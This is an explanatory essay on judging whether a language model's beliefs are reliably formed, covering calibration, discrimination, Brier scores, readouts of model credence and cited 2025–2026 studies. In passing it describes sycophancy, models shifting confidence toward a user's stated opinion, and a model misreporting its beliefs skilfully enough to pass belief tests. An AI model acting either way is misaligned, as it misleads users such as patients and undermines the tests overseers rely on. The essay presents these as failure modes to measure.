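# How to judge whether a machine's beliefs are reliably formed: calibration, response to evidence, coherence and resistance to known errors

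## What makes a belief-forming process reliable?

A belief-forming process is whatever turns a question into an answer. In a person it may be eyesight, memory or reasoning, and in a machine it is a program together with its instructions, settings and any tools it uses. Philosophers call such a process reliable when it tends to produce true beliefs, and since the 1970s one school of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, has held that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. This idea has a practical use for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people ask them questions whose answers they can't easily check. A model's "belief" here is what its outputs express about whether a claim is true, and the word implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

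A patient on a blood thinner asks a language model whether a new antibiotic is safe to take with it, and the model puts the chance that the combination is harmless at 90%. That figure is a credence, a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. Whether the patient has good reason to rely on it depends on how answers of that kind generally turn out, because a single outcome cannot settle the question. If the patient takes both drugs and comes to no harm, the result fits a credence of 0.9, but it would also fit 0.6. If the patient starts to bleed, 0.9 may still have been right, since about one in ten such combinations should turn out badly.

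A language model learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment, given the text so far. Its developers then train it further on question answering. The prompt consists of the user's question and any standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The model builds its reply by drawing one fragment after another from its probabilities, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce "harmless" one time and "avoid" the next. For this reason, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran every prompt nine times in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, shuffling the answer labels between runs to separate lucky guesses from stable knowledge. Their three models, all small or old by now, picked out the interacting pair from a list of four to six drugs in 69% to 80% of cases.

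### Goldman's proposal

*What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is the classic statement of process reliabilism. Goldman objected that earlier accounts of justification left out what caused a belief. In one of his examples, a man believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. The belief could not be false, but nobody would call it justified. Goldman then compared the processes people ordinarily distrust (wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalization) with the ones they trust (perception, memory, good reasoning) and found that the distrusted ones produce error much of the time. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it, and he defined reliability as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false".

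Goldman treats a process as a type, not a single event, because only a type can have a property such as producing truth 80% of the time. The reliability of the patient's one answer is therefore the reliability of the type of process that produced it. Goldman set no exact threshold, but he thought it clear that a process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also need not be able to defend the belief, or even know that it is justified. For a language model, this means that whether it can explain a belief eloquently does not by itself affect whether the belief is justified.

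Goldman also saw that good reasoning should not be faulted for bad premises. He called a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A model that reasons soundly from an out-of-date medication list may be reliable in this sense and still give the patient a dangerous answer.

*Grounds for trust* (2019) later applied the theory to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism". *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that knowledge requires reliability but denies that reliability is enough for reflective knowledge. Answering the patient's question requires only the point on which both sides agree, that knowledge requires reliability.

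### Track record and tendency

A process's "tendency" to produce true beliefs could mean how often it has actually produced them, or how often it would do so across a range of cases, including ones that never happen. Goldman left this open because, he argued, people ordinarily assume the two frequencies are about the same. But they can differ greatly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a man, blind from birth, whose surgeons give him perfect eyesight. He wakes, mistakes a realistic stuffed cat for a live one and dies of fright. His new vision produced only one belief, which was false, yet it would be odd to conclude that his vision was unreliable.

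A process's track record can also be better than its tendency. Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions about drug pairs by tossing a fair coin. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, but if a thousand people do this, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 62%. That person's track record is 100%, but the tendency of the process is still 50%, so we should expect about five of their next ten answers to be right. A developer who tries hundreds of prompts on a short test and keeps the best one faces a similar problem, because the best score may be partly luck.

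So the patient needs a process that tends to give correct answers, and a track record is evidence of that tendency. The evidence is better when the record is long and nobody has picked it out after the fact. A tendency always concerns some set of cases. For a language model, the relevant cases include the same question sampled again, the same question reworded, and other questions of the sort users will really ask. Those other questions make up the question population, which is the set of questions over which someone claims the process is reliable and from which test questions should come. "Reliable about common prescriptions" and "reliable about medicine" are claims about different populations. It is also hard to decide how broadly to describe the process itself, which philosophers call the generality problem.

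### What accuracy leaves out

The simplest estimate of a process's tendency to produce true beliefs is accuracy, the share of test answers that are right. Most published evaluations of language models lead with accuracy, but it doesn't measure confidence. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that two models which are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if one has low confidence in its errors and the other presents errors and correct answers with the same confidence. A patient can act sensibly on the first model's answers by ringing a pharmacist when its confidence is low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no measurement of whether confidence matched correctness.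 They offer this as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases. Sometimes the right response is to give no definite answer, so the medication benchmark in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) includes dosing questions that lack the information needed to decide.

Measuring accuracy also requires a ground truth, meaning the correct answer or, where chance is involved, the true probability. Blotske and colleagues took theirs from a standard drug reference and had three clinical pharmacists review each case. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) had a less certain ground truth in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*. They gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients, asked for serious interactions only, and compared the results with UpToDate, a reference tool that many hospitals use. The model raised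 726 alerts, and UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of them. Most of these are presumably false alarms, but some could be gaps in UpToDate, which Ceylan and colleagues treat as a comparator and not as a gold standard.

The paper's headline accuracy of 65.5% is how often the model chose the same one of two severity grades as UpToDate, for the 84 patients who had a serious interaction by UpToDate's grading. The chance that a given alert is right is far lower, since only 80 of the 726 alerts, or 11%, concerned pairs that UpToDate puts in either grade. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, because it reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is impossible if 84 of 101 patients had a serious one. Drug interactions have good reference works to measure accuracy against, but nobody can compute an accuracy for a drug that came out last month or a forecast about next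 year.

Reliability also depends on whether success will continue. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with the help of tools. They argue that a score from a single run gives no information about whether an agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow. For one of their measures, they run each task several times and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an accuracy of 50%, and so does an agent that solves each task on half of its runs. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0, so only the first agent's results help a user decide which tasks to give it.

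Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in their overall measure of reliability, although the match between confidence and success had improved noticeably. They used two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, so the results might differ for other kinds of work. A provider can also change a model without notice. Ceylan and colleagues kept their prompt and settings fixed throughout their two-week study but could not verify that the model had stayed the same.

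### Four families of test

Goldman's theory applies to outright beliefs, which are true or false, but the patient received a credence of 0.9, which is neither. One way to extend the theory is to score each credence by its distance from the truth and call a process reliable if its average score is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports an objection from the philosophers Dunn and Tang. Someone who glimpses the dim silhouette of a horse should perhaps have a credence of 0.6 that a horse is there, and a process that handles such glimpses perfectly would still never score well. The usual alternative is to test whether credences match frequencies. Matching frequencies is not enough on its own, so the remaining families of test are designed to find defects that this one misses. For each family, one can invent a system that fails it and passes the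 others. The examples below assume that 70% of the drug pairs in the question population are harmless.

Tests of calibration compare credences with outcomes. A system is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% are true, and likewise for every other credence. Suppose 70% of drug pairs are harmless, and a forecaster starts every pair at 70% harmless. It is perfectly calibrated but useless to a patient who wants to know about one particular pair. Goldman raised a case of this kind in 1986 as an objection to calibration. Dunn replied that one should also look at nearby possible worlds, where a merely lucky match would disappear. But a forecaster whose 70% reflects a stable fact about drug pairs would still be calibrated in those worlds. Reliability tests therefore also have to measure discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher credences than false ones, which this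 forecaster lacks completely. It can still pass the tests of response to evidence, coherence and resistance to known errors, since it may revise its 70% correctly when given a report on the pair, give 30% to the denial, and hold steady when the user voices an opinion. Calibration and discrimination tests both require the correct answer to every question.

Tests of response to evidence check how a system's credence changes when new information arrives. The credence before it is the prior and the credence after it is the posterior. If a type of case report is nine times as likely for a harmful pair as for a harmless one, a prior of 90% that a pair is harmless should fall to a posterior of 50%, because odds of nine to one become even. A system could give first answers that are calibrated, discriminate well and agree with one another, yet never update them. It would remain calibrated even when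 the prompt contains a report, because the pairs at 90% would be the same as before and nine in ten of them would still be harmless. Tang raised this objection to calibration as an account of reliability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Real systems show milder forms of the defect. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) made 500 medical questions progressively more uncertain. The models' accuracy fell, but their confidence changed little as clinical information was lost. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models showed low confidence when given irrelevant evidence, which should have left their confidence unchanged. A tester can run tests of this kind without knowing the answer to the question, but does need to know roughly how strong the evidence is or, failing that, to have a series of credences to check for changes that could have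 been predicted beforehand.

A set of credences is coherent if it follows the rules of logic and probability. An incoherent system might give 90% to "this pair is harmless" and, when asked separately, 40% to "this pair raises the risk of bleeding". Both claims cannot be true, so the two figures should not add up to more than 100%. The system may still be calibrated on each type of question, if it draws on different information for each, and it may respond properly to new reports and resist the user's opinions. The contradiction shows only when someone compares the two answers for the same pair. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) includes a similar check, which adds up a model's confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question and compares the total with 100%. Coherence tests are easy to run because they don't require ground truth, but they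 are also limited because a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and entirely false.

The last family of tests measures resistance to known errors, which are documented ways in which something irrelevant to the truth shifts a system's answers. Suppose a system gives calibrated and coherent credences when asked neutrally, and revises them properly in the light of reports, but raises its credence from 60% to 90% when the patient adds "I'm fairly sure these are fine together". Developers call this error sycophancy, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that training on human feedback can increase it. An opinion can be evidence, particularly if it comes from a pharmacist, so a fair test has to use opinions that carry no information, for instance by assigning them at random. The tester then asks the same question with and without the opinion. Models can also shift away from the user's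 view. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a group of wrong answers in which the models had almost no confidence when the user had proposed them, but up to 60% when the models had given them as their own. A tester can find such a shift without ground truth, provided the altered feature is sure to have no bearing on the answer, but needs ground truth to tell which of the two credences is closer to the truth.

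## How can a machine's degree of belief be measured?

Every test in these four families needs a credence, but a language model has no labelled place where it stores one. A tester has to obtain it through some procedure, called a readout, such as asking the model for a number. Different readouts can give different credences for the same question.

Economists can encourage people to report their degrees of belief honestly by paying them for accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a scheme in which a person who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose actual credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 75 cents from announcing 0.9. A payment rule that gives honest reports the highest expected payment is called a proper scoring rule.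 But a model can't receive the money, and Herrmann and Levinstein add that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Each method of reading a model's credence therefore relies on an assumption in place of this incentive.

### Four readouts

This example restates the patient's earlier question as the claim "This antibiotic is safe to take with this blood thinner." Its figures are invented.

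The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. The tester names the two drugs and asks for the probability that the combination is harmless, and the model replies, here with 0.90. That number is generated text like the rest of the reply, so treating it as the model's degree of belief assumes that whatever produces it also governs the model's other outputs about the drugs, such as whether it advises the patient to take the pill. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that later training could break this link by teaching a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

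A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its next token (a word or word fragment) can use them instead of its written answer. The prompt asks whether the claim is true or false. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.66 and "False" has 0.22, while other openings such as "It" share the remaining 0.12. Dividing 0.66 by 0.88, the total for "True" and "False", gives a credence of 0.75. This assumes that the token probabilities reflect uncertainty about the drugs and not habits of wording. A model that has read many quizzes in which most statements were true may lean towards "True" whatever the claim. One partial check is to submit the claim's denial, which should get a credence of 0.25. The result also depends on when the tester reads the probabilities, because once a model has written "so the combination is harmless", "True" is almost certain to follow.

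The third readout is the share of repeated answers that agree. If the tester asks the question 20 times in fresh conversations and 19 replies call the combination harmless, the credence is 0.95. For longer replies, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, draw several more responses to the same question and have a second model judge which contradict a given sentence in the original reply. The confidence in that sentence is the share of those responses that don't contradict it.

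This method assumes that variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the world. If a model's credence in "harmless" is 0.7, the measurement is accurate when the model gives that answer on 70% of runs, but a model that always gives the answer it considers more probable will give the same reply all 20 times, for a measured credence of 1. The share also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, even though changing it gives the model no new information about drugs. Replies can also differ because the question was vague, for instance about the dose.

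The fourth readout uses a probe, a small separate program that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from prompt to reply. The tester first runs many statements of known truth value through the model and records the activations at one layer. The probe learns to tell the true statements from the false ones using those numbers alone. In the simplest case, it finds a direction in the space of activations along which true statements lie further out than false ones. The tester then runs the claim about the antibiotic through the model, and the probe gives, say, 0.60. Treating this number as the model's degree of belief assumes that the probe has learned to detect truth and not something that merely accompanied truth in the training statements, and that the same direction works for drug interactions.

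The patient's question now has four answers: 0.90, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.60. To choose among them, a tester needs to explain what would make one of them the model's degree of belief.

### Conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein looked for that account inside the network. They thought a model's behaviour provided limited evidence because it consists only of text, whereas researchers can inspect and alter every activation. They proposed that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

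Accuracy means that the credences a probe reads from the representation should be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, because attributing beliefs to a model is worthwhile only if true beliefs help explain why it performs so well. Accuracy is difficult to test because testers can use only settled, unambiguous facts, whose truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probes scored well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some negated sentences.

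Coherence here means that the representation obeys the laws of probability, gives the same result when a tester rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, and extends to combinations such as "A and B". Otherwise it would be hard to say what the model believes. But a representation of something other than truth can also be coherent. For example, a representation of whether most Westerners believe a sentence would give largely consistent yes-or-no answers. Burns and colleagues built a probing method around consistency in 2022, but it proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on negations.

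Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A probe trained on cities and arithmetic helps the patient only if it also works for drugs, and the same goes for any subject where the tester has no answer key. However, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, and they expect that better decoding methods might recover some uniformity.

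The last condition, use, is that the model must draw on the representation when it produces its output, because a belief is supposed to guide what its holder does. Researchers can test this by pushing the activations for "Paris is in France" towards the false side and checking whether the probability of answering "True" drops. But this test covers only the simplest task. True beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as well as one that aims to inform, and the two would behave quite differently, so a tester who doesn't know what the model is trying to do can't say in general what proper use would look like.

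Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets the four conditions. The failures they cite come from probes built in 2022 and 2023, so they count against those probes more than against current models.

### Do stated probabilities fit a model's choices?

Yamin and colleagues devised a test of the condition of use that needs no access to a model's activations. They asked a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the same patient. If the stated probability is the belief behind the diagnosis, the diagnosis should contain no information about the patient's true condition beyond what the probability conveys, and diagnoses should shift towards positive as the probability rises. Neither prediction depends on how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. They prove that diagnoses that fit both predictions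 are indistinguishable from those of some roughly rational agent who holds the stated beliefs.

To illustrate the first condition, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. These estimates are perfectly calibrated. But when asked to decide, the model diagnoses heart disease in 20 of the patients. Of those 20, 12 (60%) have the disease, compared with 18 (22.5%) of the other 80. The model therefore had information that its 30% estimates left out.

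The four diagnosis tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The first two used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by a pediatrician. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions, and the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models now outperform all of these.

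In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice contained information that its stated probability lacked. To estimate how much, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the patient's condition from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the choice. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and by about 5% or 6% for each of the other models, though the uncertainty range included zero for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%.

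The second condition held up better. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices moved steadily towards a positive diagnosis as the stated probability rose, and in six more the data were compatible with a flat or rising pattern. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. A patient's overall chance of disease should equal the average of the chances given each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The language models' probabilities usually deviated from this equality by much more than a conventional statistical model's did, and models whose stated probabilities fitted their choices well were not necessarily consistent in this way.

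Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the extra information in the choices, as expected, because relabelling numbers can't add information to them. Noise in the readout might explain some of the result. Suppose a model has an orderly credence for each patient, and each stated number differs from it by a few points at random. A diagnosis in a separate conversation then gives a second noisy reading of the same credence, and two such readings predict the disease better than one, so the first condition would fail even though nothing was wrong with the beliefs.

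In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for such noise by treating the credence as a hidden quantity behind many outputs. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three prompts asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for a decision. They inferred a single credence for each case from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, predictions from a single stated number achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions from all the other answers together.

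Weaker models were less consistent when the same decision was described in different ways. They should make the same choices whether the prompt tells them to act only when the probability exceeds one third, says that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offers a bet that pays two to one. But they often required a higher credence before acting when the decision was described as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also reports a fairly good fit between models' stated probabilities and their choices. When models decided whether to take on contracts, their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated.

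These results weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, at least for capable models and single yes-or-no questions. They also make the stated number a sensible default measure of belief for such models. But Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's outputs from its other outputs, so they would not have detected a distortion common to all 16 prompts. Yamin and colleagues similarly concede that a model could pass their tests if it misreported its beliefs skilfully enough.

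### Verbal hedges

A patient is more likely to read "I think this is safe" than "0.90". Such hedges are another way to measure a model's confidence, though a model might use them in its own way. If one model used "perhaps" only when it was highly confident, the word would mislead new users, but those who knew the pattern could still interpret it correctly.

Liu and Cohan looked for such a code in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They measured a model's confidence in each sentence by the agreement between its repeated answers, and averaged this confidence for each phrase. They then used the average to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same set, and between 0.12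 and 0.29 on other sets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 on the same set to 0.26 on other sets.

The phrases also stood for similar levels of confidence. Within a question set, the spread of their average confidences was only 8% to 29% of the mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across question sets but also tied for the smallest spread, and phrases that all stand for roughly the same confidence are easy to predict and nearly useless to a reader. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So the patient can learn something from whether the model hedges, but little from which hedge it uses.

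Liu and Cohan describe the agreement between repeated answers as the model's intrinsic confidence. They found only that this agreement diverges from the model's hedges. The hedges may misstate the model's confidence, or agreement between samples may not measure confidence equally well on every kind of question, or both.

### What a failed test refutes

The same ambiguity affects every test of a model's beliefs. One can expect a model to pass a calibration test, for instance, only if its beliefs are sound and the readout measures them accurately. If the model fails, at least one of these conditions is not met, but the failure doesn't show which. A pass is ambiguous too, because two errors can cancel. If a model's credences are 15 points too low and it states each one as 15 points higher than it is, the stated numbers will be calibrated.

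The patient sees only the stated number, which combines the system's belief with any error in the readout, but whoever repairs the system needs to tell the two apart. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask follow-up questions. It might be overconfident about the diagnosis or treat questions as a burden on the user, and each fault needs a different remedy. If only the readout is wrong, correcting the numbers may be enough.

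Repetition and rewording help to separate the two. The tester asks the model the same question many times, then in several equivalent wordings, and measures how much the answers vary. This variation is the noise floor, and any supposed defect has to exceed it. Yamin and colleagues applied this idea when they told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the ordinary prompt did. For Llama, the change was substantially larger.

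The noise floor depends on how the tester divides a fixed number of questions among different wordings. Suppose repeated answers to one wording have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the averages for different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.05. To test whether the patient's opinion shifts the model's credence, a tester collects 20 answers with the opinion and 20 without. If each group uses a different single wording, the variance of each group's average is 0.05² + 0.06²/20, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.073. If each group uses five wordings of its own, four times each, the variance is 0.05²/5 + 0.06²/20, and the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.037. A shift of 0.10 could easily be noise in the first design but probably isn't in the second. Using the same wordings in both groups, as a paired test does, usually lowers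 the floor further.

The model also has to redo its reasoning in each repetition. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A tester who kept the reasoning fixed and repeated only the final question would therefore estimate the standard deviation at about 70% of its true value.

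If an apparent contradiction disappears when the tester averages over repetitions and wordings, the readout was probably noisy. If it remains, and a second readout shows it too, the contradiction is more likely to be in the beliefs themselves. A large effect of wording is harder to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition requires a belief to survive rewording, so a model whose answer depends heavily on the phrasing may have no single credence to measure. Measuring the noise floor also doesn't reveal a constant error. A model that states 90% for every drug pair, however the question is worded, has a noise floor of zero, and the tester will discover the problem only by comparing those numbers with another readout or with patients' outcomes.

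## Is it right as often as its stated confidence implies?

To measure calibration, a tester gives the model questions with known answers and records each answer with the model's stated probability that it is right. When a calibrated model gives a 90% probability, as the model did in the patient's case, nine answers in ten should be correct.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 0.9 confidence and gets seven right, and gives ten with 0.6 confidence and gets six right. A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.6 is on the diagonal, but the point for 0.9 is 0.2 below it, so the model is overconfident at that level.

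Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The example gives ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. The root-mean-square (RMS) form squares the gaps, averages them and then takes the square root, which gives √(½ × 0.2²), or about 0.14. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. If both groups had been off by 0.1, both measures would have been 0.10.

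Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, measured calibration on research mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. Models from the same family then worked on the list for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or had faulty wording, and checked the successful proofs by computer. The results for the other 87 were as follows.

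| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The stated probabilities add up to about 54 expected solutions, and the model found nine. Every point is far below the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.513. The model had estimated its chances for "one or two focused sessions", while the attempts had no fixed budget, but this difference could hardly explain so large a gap.

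### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the 20-answer example, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 0.6 the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 4.9, and dividing by 20 gives 0.245. This figure combines three quantities:

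Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, which is the overall share of right answers. Here the base rate is 13 out of 20, or 0.65, so the term is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Resolution is the average squared difference between the success rate at each confidence level and the base rate. The two success rates, 0.7 and 0.6, each differ from 0.65 by 0.05, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, which is the square of the RMS calibration error. The total is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

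Resolution lowers the score because it reflects information about which answers are right. In this example it lowers the score by only 0.0025, and overconfidence raises it by eight times as much. Someone who knew only the base rate and said 0.65 every time would have scored better.

For the conjectures, the same calculation from the table gives a calibration term of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.350, which differs slightly from the Brier score of 0.351 that Khaitan and colleagues report because of rounding and variation within the bands. So about three quarters of the score is due to miscalibration. A forecaster who knew the success rate in advance and said 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093.

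Other scoring rules allow a similar split. A proof problem in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, defines calibration error for a whole class of them. This error is the forecaster's actual loss minus the loss that would remain if each stated probability were replaced with the success rate observed at that level. For the 20 answers, the remaining loss is 0.225, and the calibration error is again 0.02.

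### What calibration misses

Two more forecasters each get 13 of 20 answers right. The constant forecaster, like the earlier one that said 70% for every drug pair, says 0.65 every time. The discriminating forecaster says 0.9 for ten answers, nine of which are right, and 0.4 for the other ten, four of which are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores differ, with 0.2275 for the constant forecaster and 0.165 for the discriminating one.

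*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses the constant forecaster to argue that calibration should not be the main criterion for judging a model's confidence. The same example also shows that a developer could reduce a model's calibration error by replacing every confidence level it states with its overall accuracy, which would make the model less informative.

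The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. The discriminating forecaster's 13 right and 7 wrong answers form 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 pairs, the wrong answer does in 4, and the other 33 are tied, so the AUROC is (54 + 16.5)/91, or 0.77.

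| Forecaster | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Constant (always 0.65) | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| Discriminating (0.9 and 0.4) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.165 | 0.77 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. It is therefore the relevant measure for deciding which answers to check first, but it can't show whether a 10% risk is really 10%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had an AUROC of 0.714 on the conjectures despite very poor calibration. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75% confidence, and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time could reasonably have started with the 17. But with only nine successes, the standard error of that AUROC is about 0.1, and Khaitan and colleagues note that some of the problems were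 closely linked.

AUROC can also be high because the test questions vary widely in difficulty. If a test mixes easy arithmetic with questions that nobody could answer, a model will separate its right answers from its wrong ones quite well just by recognizing the type of question. Recognizing the type wouldn't help the patient, whose questions are all about drugs.

### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the kind of rule behind the payment scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein described. Suppose a forecaster's actual credence in a claim is q and the forecaster states p. The Brier score that the forecaster expects is

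q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating their real credence.

Similar measures can lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, rather than its square, someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1. Forecasters would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate. ECE isn't proper either, since the constant forecaster gets a perfect score whatever its actual credence in each answer.

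The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives a penalty of −ln p when the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) when it is false. It penalises extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.999 triples the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 6.9, but raises the Brier penalty by less than a quarter. Both rules reward honest reports of confidence, so a tester can choose between them according to how much damage a nearly certain error would do.

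### Bins and small samples

The overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 is weaker evidence than it looks. A perfectly calibrated model that gave ten answers at 0.9 confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Across both groups of ten answers, its ECE would average 0.095 by chance alone, because ECE counts any gap between confidence and accuracy as error, in either direction.

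This upward bias shrinks as the sample grows. For a calibrated model that always says 0.7, the average apparent error is 0.11 with ten answers, 0.04 with a hundred and 0.01 with a thousand. The bias depends on the number of answers in each bin, so a test with hundreds of questions can still have bins with too few answers to be informative. In the conjecture study, three successes out of eight in the 80–89% band are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 69%. The overall finding is much firmer, since the 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the average forecast of 61.7%.

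Wider bins reduce noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 0.6 confidence and on 55% of an equal number it gives with 0.7 confidence. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 0.15. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the measured error is zero. Researchers also use different numbers of bins. Khaitan and colleagues used five between 0.5 and 1. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ten over the whole range, and Matta and colleagues used 20. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the formula is the same.

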